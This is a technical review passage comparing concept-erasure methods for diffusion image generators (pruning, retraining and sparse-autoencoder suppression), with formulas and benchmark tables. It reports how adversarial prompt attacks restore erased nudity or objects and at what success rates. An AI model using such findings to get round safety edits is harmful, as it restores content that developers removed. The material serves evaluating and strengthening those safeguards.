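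To test object erasure, Chavhan and colleagues pruned one class at a time from a set of ten, generated 500 images per class and labelled them with a classifier. The classifier recognised the erased class in 1.8% of images on average, against 2.7% for UCE and 12.5% for ESD. Accuracy on the other nine classes was about 80%, level with UCE and well above ESD's 67%. When the English Springer was erased, the other nine classes included no dogs, so the average does not reflect the loss of related breeds.

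Pruning the union of several objects' masks erases them together. The erased classes then scored 7%, compared with 4% for UCE. Chavhan and colleagues claim that a pruned model retains more, but the evidence is mixed. FID on COCO captions was slightly better (17.5 against 17.7), while CLIP similarity was worse (29.9 against 31.0). They expect image quality to suffer when a very large number of objects are erased, because each concept zeroes more of the model.

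Erasing styles involves a similar trade-off. Across five painters, 94% of the pruned models' images matched their prompts less closely than the original model's images did, compared with 49% for ESD and 44% for UCE. FID on unrelated captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9 with pruning, compared with 15.9 for ESD and 15.7 for UCE.

In one experiment, Chavhan and colleagues pruned the weights that scored higher for "a photo of a man" than for "a photo of a woman", and vice versa. They pruned more heavily here, at 5% per row over 20 steps. Across 35 professions, the person's apparent gender switched in 87% of cases, give or take 12 points. The failures clustered in strongly gendered jobs such as carpenter and secretary, and sometimes the person disappeared from the picture. Pruning can evidently push the model towards a neighbouring alternative, but the developer can't choose which one.

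### The same test two years later

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with the original settings in *Roots Beneath the Cut*. They needed pruned models to test whether someone with the weights could undo the pruning. Their object test covered 12 classes, six of them outside the 2024 set. The figures below are averages or reductions relative to the unedited model.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
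|---|---|---|
| Erased objects recognised | 1.8% | 8% |
| Other objects recognised | 80% | 80% |
| Fewer nude images, I2P | 94% | 84% |
| Fewer nude images, MMA-Diffusion | 96% | 93% |
| Fewer nude images, Ring-A-Bell | 85% | 78% |
| Style images matching the prompt less closely | 94% | 82% |

ConceptPrune still works, but it erases less completely on every measure. The two teams may have used different detector settings, since Zhang and colleagues found nudity in only 461 of the unedited model's I2P images, while the earlier team found it in 796. For objects, much of the shortfall comes from two of the new classes, starfish and spider webs, which the classifier still recognised in 32% and 22% of images. It recognised mountain bikes and candles in only 1% and never recognised the chain saw.

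The unchanged 80% for other objects is the more informative number, because Zhang and colleagues also measured the unedited model, which scored 93%. Removing a single object therefore lowered accuracy on the others by 13 points, although 80% had looked like good preservation in the 2024 comparison with UCE. Removing parachutes lowered accuracy on the other classes to 74%, whereas removing golf balls lowered it by only about five points.

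Monet is the clearest case of strong erasure doing wider damage. After pruning, every image generated for his paintings matched its prompt less closely than the original model's did, the strongest erasure among the five painters. But FID on unrelated captions worsened from 18.4 to 25.4, while it stayed at 21 or below for each of the other four. This suggests that the pruned weights also help generate ordinary images, such as photographs of kitchens and buses.

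### Learning which weights to cut

ConceptPrune chooses weights by a fixed formula and doesn't check during selection whether the concept has been erased. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, which appeared in the same month as ConceptPrune, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) use an erasure objective to choose what to prune. They began by asking why a concept erased by ESD comes back under adversarial prompts.

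Yang and colleagues first looked for what they call concept neurons, which are whole channels in the U-Net's convolutional blocks, not single weights. They ran the original model and an ESD-edited copy on prompts containing the concept and, in each of 22 layers, picked the five channels whose activity was reduced most in the edited copy. When they gave the edited model adversarial prompts, the same channels became active again, and their activity changed more than that of other channels at every denoising step the researchers examined.

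This is some evidence that units carry a concept however someone evokes it, at least with prompts. ESD had suppressed the channels for the usual wording, but they could still respond to a different one. However, the search finds the channels that ESD suppressed, which may not be all the channels that draw the concept. It also measures absolute change, so channels that were already highly active will tend to score higher.

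Yang and colleagues switched off the concept neurons directly by zeroing the top channel in each layer. This improved erasure under both plain and adversarial prompts but worsened FID on COCO captions from 14.32 to 17.31. They suspect that the channels also contribute to other concepts, such as colours and materials.

They therefore pruned single weights and learned which ones. Each weight in $\theta$ gets a mask value in $M$, and training looks for the mask that brings the model closest to ESD's target $y$, the original prediction with its guidance reversed:

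$$\min_{M \in \{0,1\}^p} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta \odot M}(z_t, t, c) - y\big\|^2$$

Gradient descent cannot optimize a mask value that can only be 0 or 1, so during training each mask value is a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-10m})$, of an adjustable number $m$. Every $m$ starts at 1, so every mask value starts very close to 1 and the model is almost unchanged. After 250 training steps, mask values of 0.5 or less become 0 and the rest become 1. The remaining weights keep their original values.

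For nudity, the final mask removed 0.0012% of weights, about a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune removes. On I2P, a detector counted 817 exposed body parts for the original model, 122 for ESD and 19 for the pruned version, P-ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk brought nudity back in 14% of cases for P-ESD and 60% for ESD. These rates are not on the same scale as ConceptPrune's, since Chavhan and colleagues measured 76.1% for ESD with the same attack, but the gap between ESD and the pruned model is much wider here than in their results. P-ESD's FID was 13.60, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.64.

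Pruning does not guarantee such gains by itself. When Yang and colleagues replaced ESD's target with that of Ablating Concepts, a method that steers the model towards a related harmless concept, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 64% of cases, down from 83% without pruning. Pruning also helped little with objects. The attack's success rate fell from 42% under ESD to 36% under P-ESD for churches, but rose from 10% to 14% for garbage trucks.

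In one comparison, they removed the smallest 10% of the model's weights either before or after using ESD to erase nudity, without considering which weights held the concept. This also made the erasure more robust, although less so than P-ESD. Some of the benefit of pruning may come from leaving fewer connections for an attack to exploit, rather than from removing the weights that hold the concept.

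When using P-ESD to erase nudity and objects, Yang and colleagues pruned only outside the cross-attention layers, so the change applies to image activations from any source, whatever the conditioning. For styles, they pruned only inside those layers, mostly in the value matrices, so the effect depends on the conditioning, much as it does in UCE. In both cases, the training signal comes from the concept's name, as in ESD.

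### Cutting and then retraining

Other researchers find the weights that matter for a concept but go on to retrain the model. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *Scissorhands*, begin by asking how much the loss on unwanted data would change if one weight were zero. Testing every weight separately would take far too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right]$$

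A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. Unlike Wanda's score, this one accounts for everything between the weight and the model's output. If a hidden unit responded strongly to churches but had no effect on the final picture, its connections would get high scores from Wanda but not from the gradient-based measure.

Scissorhands then overwrites the highest-scoring weights with fresh random values, which damages the model's other abilities too. To repair them, Wu and Harandi retrain the whole model to lower its loss on the data to keep and raise its loss on the data to forget. The two aims can clash. Learning to draw castles well might bring churches back, for example. At each training step they therefore compare the proposed gradient $g_o$ with the gradient $g_f$ of the loss on the unwanted data. If the two point in broadly the same direction, the update would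 help the model to relearn what it should forget, so they subtract the shared part:

$$g = g_o - \frac{\langle g_o, g_f\rangle}{\langle g_f, g_f\rangle}\, g_f$$

The resulting update is perpendicular to $g_f$, so a small step along it barely changes the unwanted loss. For example, if $g_o = (1,1)$ and $g_f = (1,0)$, the update is $(0,1)$.

Wu and Harandi tested how much each part of Scissorhands contributes by making an image classifier forget a tenth of its training images. A classifier retrained without those images labelled 94.8% of them correctly, so that was the target. Scissorhands scored 95.4%. Without the subtraction it scored 98.1%, so the model had relearned much of what it should have forgotten. Starting the overwritten weights at zero instead of at random gave 96.1%. The starting values seem to matter less than controlling what the model relearns during retraining.

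*SalUn* (2023), by Chongyu Fan and colleagues, also ranks weights by the gradient of the loss on unwanted data. It then retrains only the highest-ranked weights, without erasing them first, on the unwanted data with random labels. In an image generator the prompt serves as the label, so the model learns to associate "church" with something else. Wu and Harandi object that a network can learn what its training images look like even when the labels are wrong. If they are right, SalUn might mainly change which words produce images of churches. Results from tests without text will be relevant to this question.

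When Wu and Harandi generated 1,000 images from the plain prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", the detector found no exposed sensitive content under either method. It flagged a few images on I2P, but seven of the nine Scissorhands images flagged for exposed female breasts were false alarms. Differences of a few dozen images out of 4,703, such as those between the best methods on I2P, are therefore unreliable. Wu and Harandi also acknowledge that some erasures are incomplete and that balancing erasure against image quality remains difficult.

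As with ESD-u, the retrained weights may respond to one kind of input but not another. However, retraining can repair collateral damage, and ConceptPrune has no step that does this.

Zhang and colleagues made a rough comparison of the ways of choosing weights to prune. When they pruned the weights that Scissorhands and SalUn flag as critical, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 21% of images for each method, against 8% for ConceptPrune. This is some evidence for using Wanda's scores to guide pruning. It is little evidence of how well Scissorhands and SalUn work as their developers intended, since both rely heavily on retraining.

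### Later variants and transformer-based generators

*Sculpting Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends pruning to several concepts at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, it adds dynamic masks and an optimisation step that takes the concepts into account, so that forgetting stays stable as the number of concepts grows.

Zhang and colleagues suggest filling the pruned positions with small random values, because a visible pattern of zeros helps anyone who wants to undo the pruning. For most of the noise levels they tried, the erased classes stayed between 7% and 10%, close to the 8% for zeros. Only very large values spoiled the model's other pictures. The erasure therefore appears to depend on removing the learned values, whether or not zeros replace them. The change also remains uniform, since the random values stay fixed after the developer draws them.

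All of these experiments used Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a transformer and learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image, rather than predicting the noise itself. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes older erasure methods' only partial removal of concepts from FLUX to its lack of separate cross-attention layers. However, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that UCE suppressed most target objects on FLUX, although some churches and gas pumps remained. The same paper reports that, as of its publication in April, pruning had no direct support in flow-matching models.

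Pruning ought to transfer fairly easily, because transformers have feed-forward layers too. By September 2026 Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, had adapted ConceptPrune to FLUX.1-dev, which has 76 such layers where Stable Diffusion has 16. They wanted erased models on which to test a way of restoring concepts. Before any attempt at restoration, classifiers found the erased concept in these shares of images:

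| Erased concept | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit nudity | 23.9% | 9.5% |
| Violence | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Van Gogh, top three | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Picasso, top three | 26.0% | 10.0% |

So ConceptPrune can run on a transformer. It partly erased the two painters' styles and nudity, each of which still appeared in a minority of images. The lower rate of nudity on FLUX doesn't necessarily mean that pruning works better there, since FLUX may generate less nudity even without pruning. The style figures come from 50 prompts per painter, and the difference for Van Gogh is a single image.

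The Stable Diffusion column is more surprising. Tae and colleagues chose I2P prompts that are likely to produce nudity and counted only the explicit categories, yet nearly a quarter of the pruned model's images contained nudity. In the 2024 experiments, the pruned model produced about 6% as many nude images as the original. The two teams used different versions of the model and different selections of prompts, which may account for some of the gap. Violence, which Chavhan and colleagues had not tried to erase, still appeared in almost half the images. It is a much looser category than a painter or a parachute, and a few pairs of prompts may not be enough to define it.

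Uniform action is also harder to establish on FLUX because many of its feed-forward layers process word vectors alongside image vectors. A weight that stands out in paired prompts may therefore be one the model uses to process text.

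## Sparse features and how they are suppressed

Pruning to erase Monet's style also worsened unrelated pictures, perhaps because a single weight in a diffusion model can contribute to several concepts. Sparse autoencoders divide the network's computation more finely, into features that are each meant to represent something a person could recognise, such as a church or a kind of brushwork. Researchers had used them mostly to interpret language models before Cywiński and Deja presented SAeUron at ICML in 2025.

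### From an activation to a few features

At each denoising step, the block that SAeUron works on outputs a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. The SAE handles one position at a time and has no information about where in the picture it lies. For the activation $x$ at one position, the encoder computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(a)$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that centres the activations. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, so $a$ has 20,480 entries, sixteen times as many as $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with $k = 32$ in SAeUron. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from what is left:

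$$\hat x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is the feature's strength. Each $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix, and training keeps its length at one. At most 32 of the 20,480 features contribute to any one position.

Limiting the number of active features gives each one a chance of representing a recognizable concept. If all 20,480 could be active at once, the SAE could copy the activation exactly using arbitrary directions. With only 32, it reconstructs activations better by learning directions that recur across many pictures. The training objective includes nothing specific to churches, so a church feature emerges only if it helps reconstruct many activations from few features.

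A fixed limit is wasteful, though, because a patch of empty sky needs fewer features than a carved doorway. Cywiński and Deja therefore train with BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of activations. Suppose $k = 1$ and the features have strengths (5, 4, 1) in one activation and (2, 1, 0) in another. TopK keeps the 5 and the 2, whereas BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4 and leaves the second activation with only the offset. In the trained SAEs, an image uses 8,192 active features on average, or 32 for each of its 256 positions. The centre tends to get more of them and the borders fewer, except at the corners. During image generation, $k$ is again a fixed number per position.

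The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a correction for unused features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

A feature that never makes it into the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss doesn't change it and it stays useless. SAeUron counts a feature as dead after 10 million training activations in which it was never active. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of SAE and describes the correction in more detail. The strongest dead features have to reconstruct the error left by the live features, so they can become active again. The weight $\alpha$ is 1/32. SAeUron's SAE for objects still had some dead features when training ended, while its SAE for styles had none.

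The two SAEs left 18.1% and 19.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Always predicting the average activation would leave 100% unexplained.

The 81,600 training prompts come from 80 sentences for each of 20 objects, with each sentence used once unchanged and once in each of 50 styles. Over 50 denoising steps and 256 positions, the prompts produce about a billion activations per block. By contrast, Tian and colleagues train their text-encoder SAE on one vector per word token. Training on a single workstation graphics card took 28 hours for the object SAE and 59 hours for the style SAE. Cywiński and Deja list the storage needed for the activations among the method's limitations.

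### Choosing a block and its features

To decide where to put the SAEs, Cywiński and Deja bypassed the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time, passing each block's input straight to the next block. Bypassing up.1.2 removed almost all trace of the original style, while bypassing up.1.1 did the most damage to objects. SAeUron therefore uses one SAE at the output of up.1.1 to erase objects and another at the output of up.1.2 to erase styles. Both blocks are in the half of the U-Net that returns to full resolution.

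In the sample pictures, objects remained visible even when up.1.1 was bypassed entirely. Other parts of the network can evidently draw much of an object without that block. This is a problem for the no-rebuilding premise, and it may help explain why SAeUron does more than delete features.

To find the features for a concept, the developer generates validation images with and without it and averages each feature's strength over each set. Writing $\mu_c(i,t)$ for the average strength of feature $i$ at step $t$ with the concept and $\mu_{\neg c}(i,t)$ for the average without it, the score is

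$$\text{score}(i,t) = \frac{\mu_c(i,t)}{\sum_j \mu_c(j,t)} - \frac{\mu_{\neg c}(i,t)}{\sum_j \mu_{\neg c}(j,t)}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. A feature that makes up 3% of the activity in pictures of churches and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.029. A feature that responds to sky and makes up 5% of the activity in both sets scores zero.

SAeUron assigns a feature to a concept only if its score is above a very high percentile. For styles, the cutoff is the 99.999th percentile, which leaves one feature at each denoising step. For objects, it is a tuned value between the 99.99th and 99.999th percentiles. These cutoffs are much stricter than ConceptPrune's second condition, which accepts any increase. SAeUron also selects features separately for each step, so the features it targets can change as the image forms.

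When Cywiński and Deja tried to identify a picture's style from its features, accuracy began to rise only around the 30th of 100 steps. ConceptPrune selects its style weights from roughly the first ten of 50 steps, which is proportionally earlier. This somewhat strengthens the suspicion that some of the weights it prunes relay the words of the prompt.

### Suppressing a feature

During generation, SAeUron passes the activation at every position through the SAE and changes each chosen feature by the rule

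$$z_i' = \begin{cases} m_c\,\mu_c(i,t)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i > \mu(i,t)\\ z_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $m_c$ is a negative multiplier set for the concept and $\mu(i,t)$ is the feature's average strength over the whole validation set.

The average is a low threshold for a specific feature. If a church feature has strength 4 on a quarter of the positions in church pictures, and one picture in twenty shows a church, its average is 0.05. TopK may exclude more cases than this threshold does. A faint church in the distance might not bring the feature into the top 32 at any position, and the feature's strength would then be zero, leaving nothing to suppress.

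The rule depends on the model's activations, not on the words in the prompt. "A village with a tall steeple" can therefore trigger the suppression without the word "church", while a prompt containing that word has no such effect if the feature is absent from the activations. The rule applies to each position separately, so a dog standing beside a church should keep its own activations. A prompt attack on SAeUron can succeed only if the wording makes the model draw the concept through unselected features, or despite the suppression.

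Suppose a chosen feature has strength 3 and the total factor is −1. The new strength is −3, so the activation moves by

$$(-3 - 3)\,d = -6\,d$$

or six times the feature's direction, backwards. Setting the feature to zero would have moved it by only −3 times the direction. In SAeUron the total factor also includes the feature's average on pictures of the concept. If that average were 2 and the multiplier −1, the factor would be −2 and the movement −9 times the direction.

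A multiplier of −1 worked for all 50 styles, but the multiplier had to be tuned separately for each object, from −1 for jellyfish and towers to −30 for cats and frogs. In the example above, −30 would move the activation by −183 times the direction. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that such interventions often take activations outside the model's normal range and leave severe visual artefacts.

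Before passing the result on, SAeUron adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The output is then

$$x' = \hat x' + (x - \hat x) = x + \sum_{i \in F_c}(z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $\hat x'$ is the activation rebuilt from the changed strengths and $F_c$ is the set of features chosen for concept $c$. If no chosen feature is active enough to trigger the rule, the sum is zero and the activation goes through exactly as it was. Without the correction, every activation in every picture would lose nearly a fifth of its variance at each step, whether or not the picture had anything to do with the concept.

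### Two predictions, one of them used in training

Cywiński and Deja trained the SAEs on the prompted prediction alone but apply them to both. How much this mismatch matters depends on guidance. At a strength of 9, the setting they used to collect the training data, a change of $\delta_c$ to the prompted prediction and $\delta_\varnothing$ to the text-free one alters the combined prediction by

$$9\,\delta_c - 8\,\delta_\varnothing$$

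If the prompt asks for a church, the church features should activate more strongly in the prompted prediction. That would make $\delta_c$ the larger change, and guidance would magnify the difference. When the prompt is empty, the two runs receive identical inputs and make identical predictions, so the total change is just $\delta_\varnothing$. Guidance then no longer amplifies the suppression, and the SAE is working on activations it wasn't trained on. But guidance no longer amplifies the church either, so it isn't obvious whether erasure becomes weaker on balance.

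Besides the classifier test on text-free predictions, one experiment suggests that the features affect the image even without text. The developers generated images from an empty prompt, adding the directions of the features selected for a style at every step, and the images took on that style. The later layers can therefore produce the style from these directions without any words in the prompt.

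This shows that the features can cause the style, but it doesn't test the sharing premise for a style that comes from the starting noise. A useful first check would be to measure how much variance the SAE leaves unexplained on text-free activations, including those from inverted paintings. If it were far above 20%, much of the concept could be in the unexplained part, which SAeUron adds back.

### Results on UnlearnCanvas

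UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark, consists of pictures of 20 objects in 50 styles. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on those pictures and classifiers that recognise each style and object. To test a method for erasing Van Gogh's style, for example, the tester generates pictures of every object in every style and records how often the classifiers fail to detect Van Gogh's style when the prompt asked for it, how often they recognise the other 49 styles, and how often they recognise the objects.

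The table gives these percentages for SAeUron and four methods from earlier in this report. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
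| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Scissorhands | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 |

For styles, SAeUron has clearly the best balance between removing the target and preserving everything else. ESD and UCE remove slightly more but damage the other styles, and UCE also damages half the objects. For objects, SalUn beats SAeUron on all three measures. After SAeUron removes an object, the classifier recognises the picture's style only 77% of the time. SAeUron's FID was 61.4, close to SalUn's 61.1 and far better than UCE's 182.0.

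These conditions favour SAeUron. Its SAEs were trained on the same 50 styles and 20 objects, though with different prompts, and its developers tuned the settings for each object on validation data. They took the other methods' figures from the benchmark's own results. To test unfamiliar concepts, they trained another SAE on a random half of the styles. It removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others, and in the unfamiliar half only 67.4% of the styles meant to survive remained recognisable. An SAE can therefore remove some concepts missing from its training data, but not reliably.

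A developer can erase several concepts without further training by adding their features to the list of those to suppress. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles in sequence, including Abstractionism and Van Gogh. Removal remained effective and the model kept its other abilities, while competing methods damaged the model more with each style removed. Combinations of concepts are harder to erase, because they can share features with other combinations. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that using SAeUron to remove cartoon-style dogs also damaged cartoon-style flowers.

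UnlearnDiffAtk optimised five extra tokens in front of each prompt, and succeeded when the classifier's top prediction was the erased concept. SAeUron's removal rate for styles hardly fell under this attack, while competing methods lost much of theirs. SAeUron's removal rate for objects fell considerably.

Cywiński and Deja argue that most of the successful attacks on erased objects are spurious. SAeUron removes the object without putting another in its place, so the classifier's label is almost random, and an attack that tries many prompts will eventually get the right label by chance. They report that the average CLIP similarity between the picture and the object's name was 0.233 before the attack and 0.240 after a successful one. Their sample pictures also show no sign of the objects returning. The argument is plausible, but the comparison lacks a figure for pictures that do contain the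 object, so it is hard to judge how small a rise of 0.007 is. Chance labels affect any erasure that leaves an empty scene, and they make attack success rates less reliable for objects than for styles.

### Compared with pruning

SAeUron's SAE is a detachable 0.2-gigabyte module, whereas ConceptPrune sets some of the generator's own weights to zero. With a separate module, a developer who keeps control of the program can switch a concept's suppression on or off without changing the generator. Kim and colleagues count being able to remove the module among the benefits of this approach. Reversing ConceptPrune requires restoring the original weights.

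Pruning adds no overhead to image generation, but running an SAE does. Cywiński and Deja put SAeUron's overhead at 10%. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 73.3% on SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. The SAE added about half a second to the 0.68 seconds an image normally took. At their assumed price of $4 per hour for a graphics processor, that adds roughly $560 per million images. The two teams used different models, so neither figure applies to SAE erasure in general.

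SAeUron is much easier to inspect than ConceptPrune. A developer can colour each position in an image by how strongly a feature is active there, and so see what the feature responds to before suppressing it. The features selected for butterflies were active on butterflies in every style shown, and those for a brick-like style were active on the background but not on the object. When GPT-4o was asked to describe the highlighted regions for one set of features, it mentioned the eyes, faces and ears of rabbits. A ConceptPrune mask lists millions of individual weights, which can't be viewed in this way.

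A coloured map shows where a feature is active, but one has to change the feature to find out what it does. Jiang and colleagues zeroed groups of nudity features on the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts. Zeroing three features that were active on breasts reduced detections of breasts from 283 to 7, which confirms that the model relied on them. Detections also fell from 115 to 38 for armpits and from 132 to 52 for bellies. Either the label a person would give these features from the map is too narrow, or covering one part of the body tends to cover the rest.

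SAEs can also help to inspect other erasure methods. Shi and colleagues train an SAE on the original model, then keep it fixed and compare its feature responses before and after an erasure. Xiahou and colleagues list the 20 most active features before and after. Successful erasure should change the list for the target concept but not the lists for other concepts. ConceptPrune scored 0.58 and ESD 0.76 on a scale where an unedited model would get 0.5 and a perfect edit 1. ConceptPrune's lists for unrelated prompts changed a great deal, which agrees with the damage to other classes that Zhang and colleagues found when they repeated the pruning experiments. But an SAE's features may not be the right units for judging every edit, and Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may favour methods that use SAEs, such as their own.

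### Moving the change into the weights

Two methods from 2026 use an SAE to decide what to change and then fine-tune the generator, so that nobody has to run the SAE afterwards. In PEAK, Jiang and colleagues score each feature by its average strength multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it is among the most active. They keep features that score highly on prompts for the target and not on matched prompts without it. A copy of the generator then trains against two losses. One penalises any activity in the chosen features:

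$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{mean of } z_i^2 \text{ over the chosen features}$$

The second loss penalises any difference from the original model in the remaining features. Without it, nudity disappeared along with nearly everything else, and FID on ordinary captions rose from 41.6 to 184.9. Training takes 100 steps per concept.

On I2P prompts, PEAK reduced the number of exposed body parts the detector found from 582 to 6. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack produced nudity in 16.1% of cases with PEAK, compared with 98.3% for the original model and 83.1% for ESD. When PEAK was used to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier still recognised the style in 13.7% of images, about the same as with UCE.

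A control experiment supports the choice of features. When Jiang and colleagues trained against seven random features instead, the count on I2P rose slightly to 619, so fine-tuning alone does not erase nudity from ordinary prompts. But the number of successful MMA-Diffusion prompts fell from 965 to 470 out of 1,000. Adversarial prompts seem fragile enough that almost any change to the weights defeats many of them, so low success rates on prompts written in advance may overstate how well a concept has been erased.

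PEAK's erasure may depend on the conditioning, because by default it updates only the cross-attention layers, which take the text as an input. The SAE helps choose the fine-tuning goal, but the finished model does not apply a fixed function to the image activation. PEAK therefore lacks the uniform action that made SAeUron interesting.

Jiang and colleagues also tried updating everything except cross-attention, which comes closer to acting uniformly. With this version, the detector found 18 exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 6 for the cross-attention version, and 24 MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 8. FID was better, at 35.0 compared with 41.6. They chose the cross-attention version for its balance of erasure and image quality, which is sensible if prompts are the only threat. The other version might work better for a concept that enters through the starting noise.

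ConceptACP, the method in *Concept Acupuncturist*, fine-tunes a single block of the generator. Xiahou and colleagues record the block's inputs and outputs during generation, use an SAE to compute what the outputs would be with the concept's features suppressed, and train the block to produce those outputs itself. Training on these stored input-output pairs avoids running the rest of the generator and cuts training time by 46%. The block includes cross-attention, so the altered part again takes text as an input.

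### SDXL and FLUX

Most SAE erasure has used Stable Diffusion 1.x. Xiahou and colleagues also tested SDXL, a larger U-Net model, and its fast version, SDXL-Turbo. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on four blocks of SDXL-Turbo. Nudity showed up most clearly in a block in the half of the U-Net that reduces resolution, whereas SAeUron works in the half that restores it. A developer therefore cannot assume that the right position for an SAE in one generator will be right in another.

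Their comparison is one of the few to include both SAeUron and ConceptPrune. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer found the erased concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. The second is FID on unrelated prompts, measured against the unedited model.

| Generator | ConceptPrune | SAeUron | ConceptACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 38.8 / 27.3 | 43.7 / 27.9 | 80.0 / 29.8 |
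| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 45.0 / 37.4 | 22.9 / 27.8 | 69.1 / 30.5 |
| SDXL | 77.9 / 197.3 | 42.1 / 47.4 | 89.2 / 43.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.3 / 81.1 | 97.4 / 266.8 | 95.4 / 82.3 |

The older methods, SAeUron and ConceptPrune, did not transfer well. SAeUron removed fewer than half the concepts on SDXL and SDXL-Turbo. In the nudity test with four steps, the classifier detected no nudity in 24.8% of SAeUron's images, compared with 11.6% of the unedited model's. ConceptPrune removed more concepts on SDXL but badly damaged unrelated images.

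The last row warrants caution because both methods did much worse than in earlier tests. SAeUron's FID of 266.8 means that it had wrecked the generator's ordinary output, whereas it performed far better on UnlearnCanvas. ConceptPrune removed churches in only 28% of images, whereas Chavhan and colleagues had found that a classifier recognised an erased object in just 1.8%. Xiahou and colleagues reimplemented both methods to compare them with their own, and different prompts and classifiers account for some of the gap. Both methods also depend on settings that have to be tuned for each concept. The results show more clearly that SAeUron needs substantial retuning on a new generator than how well it would work once retuned.

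The ranking changes on adversarial prompts for nudity. With SDXL-Turbo at four steps, prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.4% of the time against ConceptPrune, 6.0% against ConceptACP and 18.1% against SAeUron. However, the attack used prompts optimised against Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it could not adapt to the edited models. Even on the unedited SDXL-Turbo, the prompts produced nudity only 36.6% of the time, far less often than a plain request. Adversarial prompts for parachutes succeeded slightly more often against SAeUron (34.2%) than against the unedited model (29.2%).

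There is even less evidence for FLUX.1-dev. Jiang and colleagues bypassed its transformer blocks one at a time, found that block 35 mattered most for objects, and used an SAE there to guide PEAK. In their sample images, the target disappears and the rest of the scene remains, but they report no removal or attack rates for FLUX.

An SAE that stays in place during generation might suit FLUX better than pruning in one respect, because it could read and change only the image vectors, which remain separate from the word vectors. FLUX uses some feed-forward weights for both words and images, so zeroing one of them also alters how the model handles the text.

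## Whether one feature stands for one concept

Suppressing a feature erases a concept cleanly only if the feature represents all of that concept and nothing else. An ideal church feature would be active wherever the picture shows part of a church and inactive everywhere else, and its direction would account for everything church-like in the activation. Setting its strength to zero would then remove only churches. Real SAEs fall short of this ideal in three ways, which several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to correct or avoid.

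### Splitting, overlap and remainder

*Splitting* occurs when several features each cover part of a concept. Suppressing one of them leaves the rest of the concept in the image. The developer can suppress more features, but then has to search for the right number.

*Overlap* occurs when several concepts use the same feature. SAE training encourages this, because a feature for four-legged animals helps reconstruct cats, dogs and horses while using only one of the 32 active places. Suppressing that feature to erase horses also damages images of cats and dogs.

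The *remainder* is whatever part of the concept the SAE fails to reconstruct, which SAeUron passes on unchanged.

Suppose that at one position in a picture of a horse the activation is

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + e$$

where feature 1 responds to horses' heads, feature 2 to horses' bodies and feature 3 to any four-legged animal, and $e$ is the reconstruction error. Zeroing feature 1 leaves $z_2 d_2$, so much of the horse survives. Zeroing feature 3 as well would harm dogs. Anything about the horse in $e$ stays whichever features the developer picks.

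Setting feature 1 to a strongly negative strength might still hide the horse by overwhelming what is left. This could explain why SAeUron needs such large negative multipliers for some objects.

### Tying each concept to one feature

To prevent splitting, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, train the SAE with labels. They start from an ordinary SAE and assign each of UnlearnCanvas's 20 objects and 50 styles to the feature that scores highest for it. They then continue training with an extra loss for every concept $c$ that the prompt names:

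$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here $v_c$ is the value of the assigned feature before the top-$k$ selection, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when $v_c$ is 0 and about 0.05 when $v_c$ is 3, so training makes the feature respond strongly whenever its concept is present. Of two smaller terms, one penalises correlation between object features and style features, and the other penalises activity in general.

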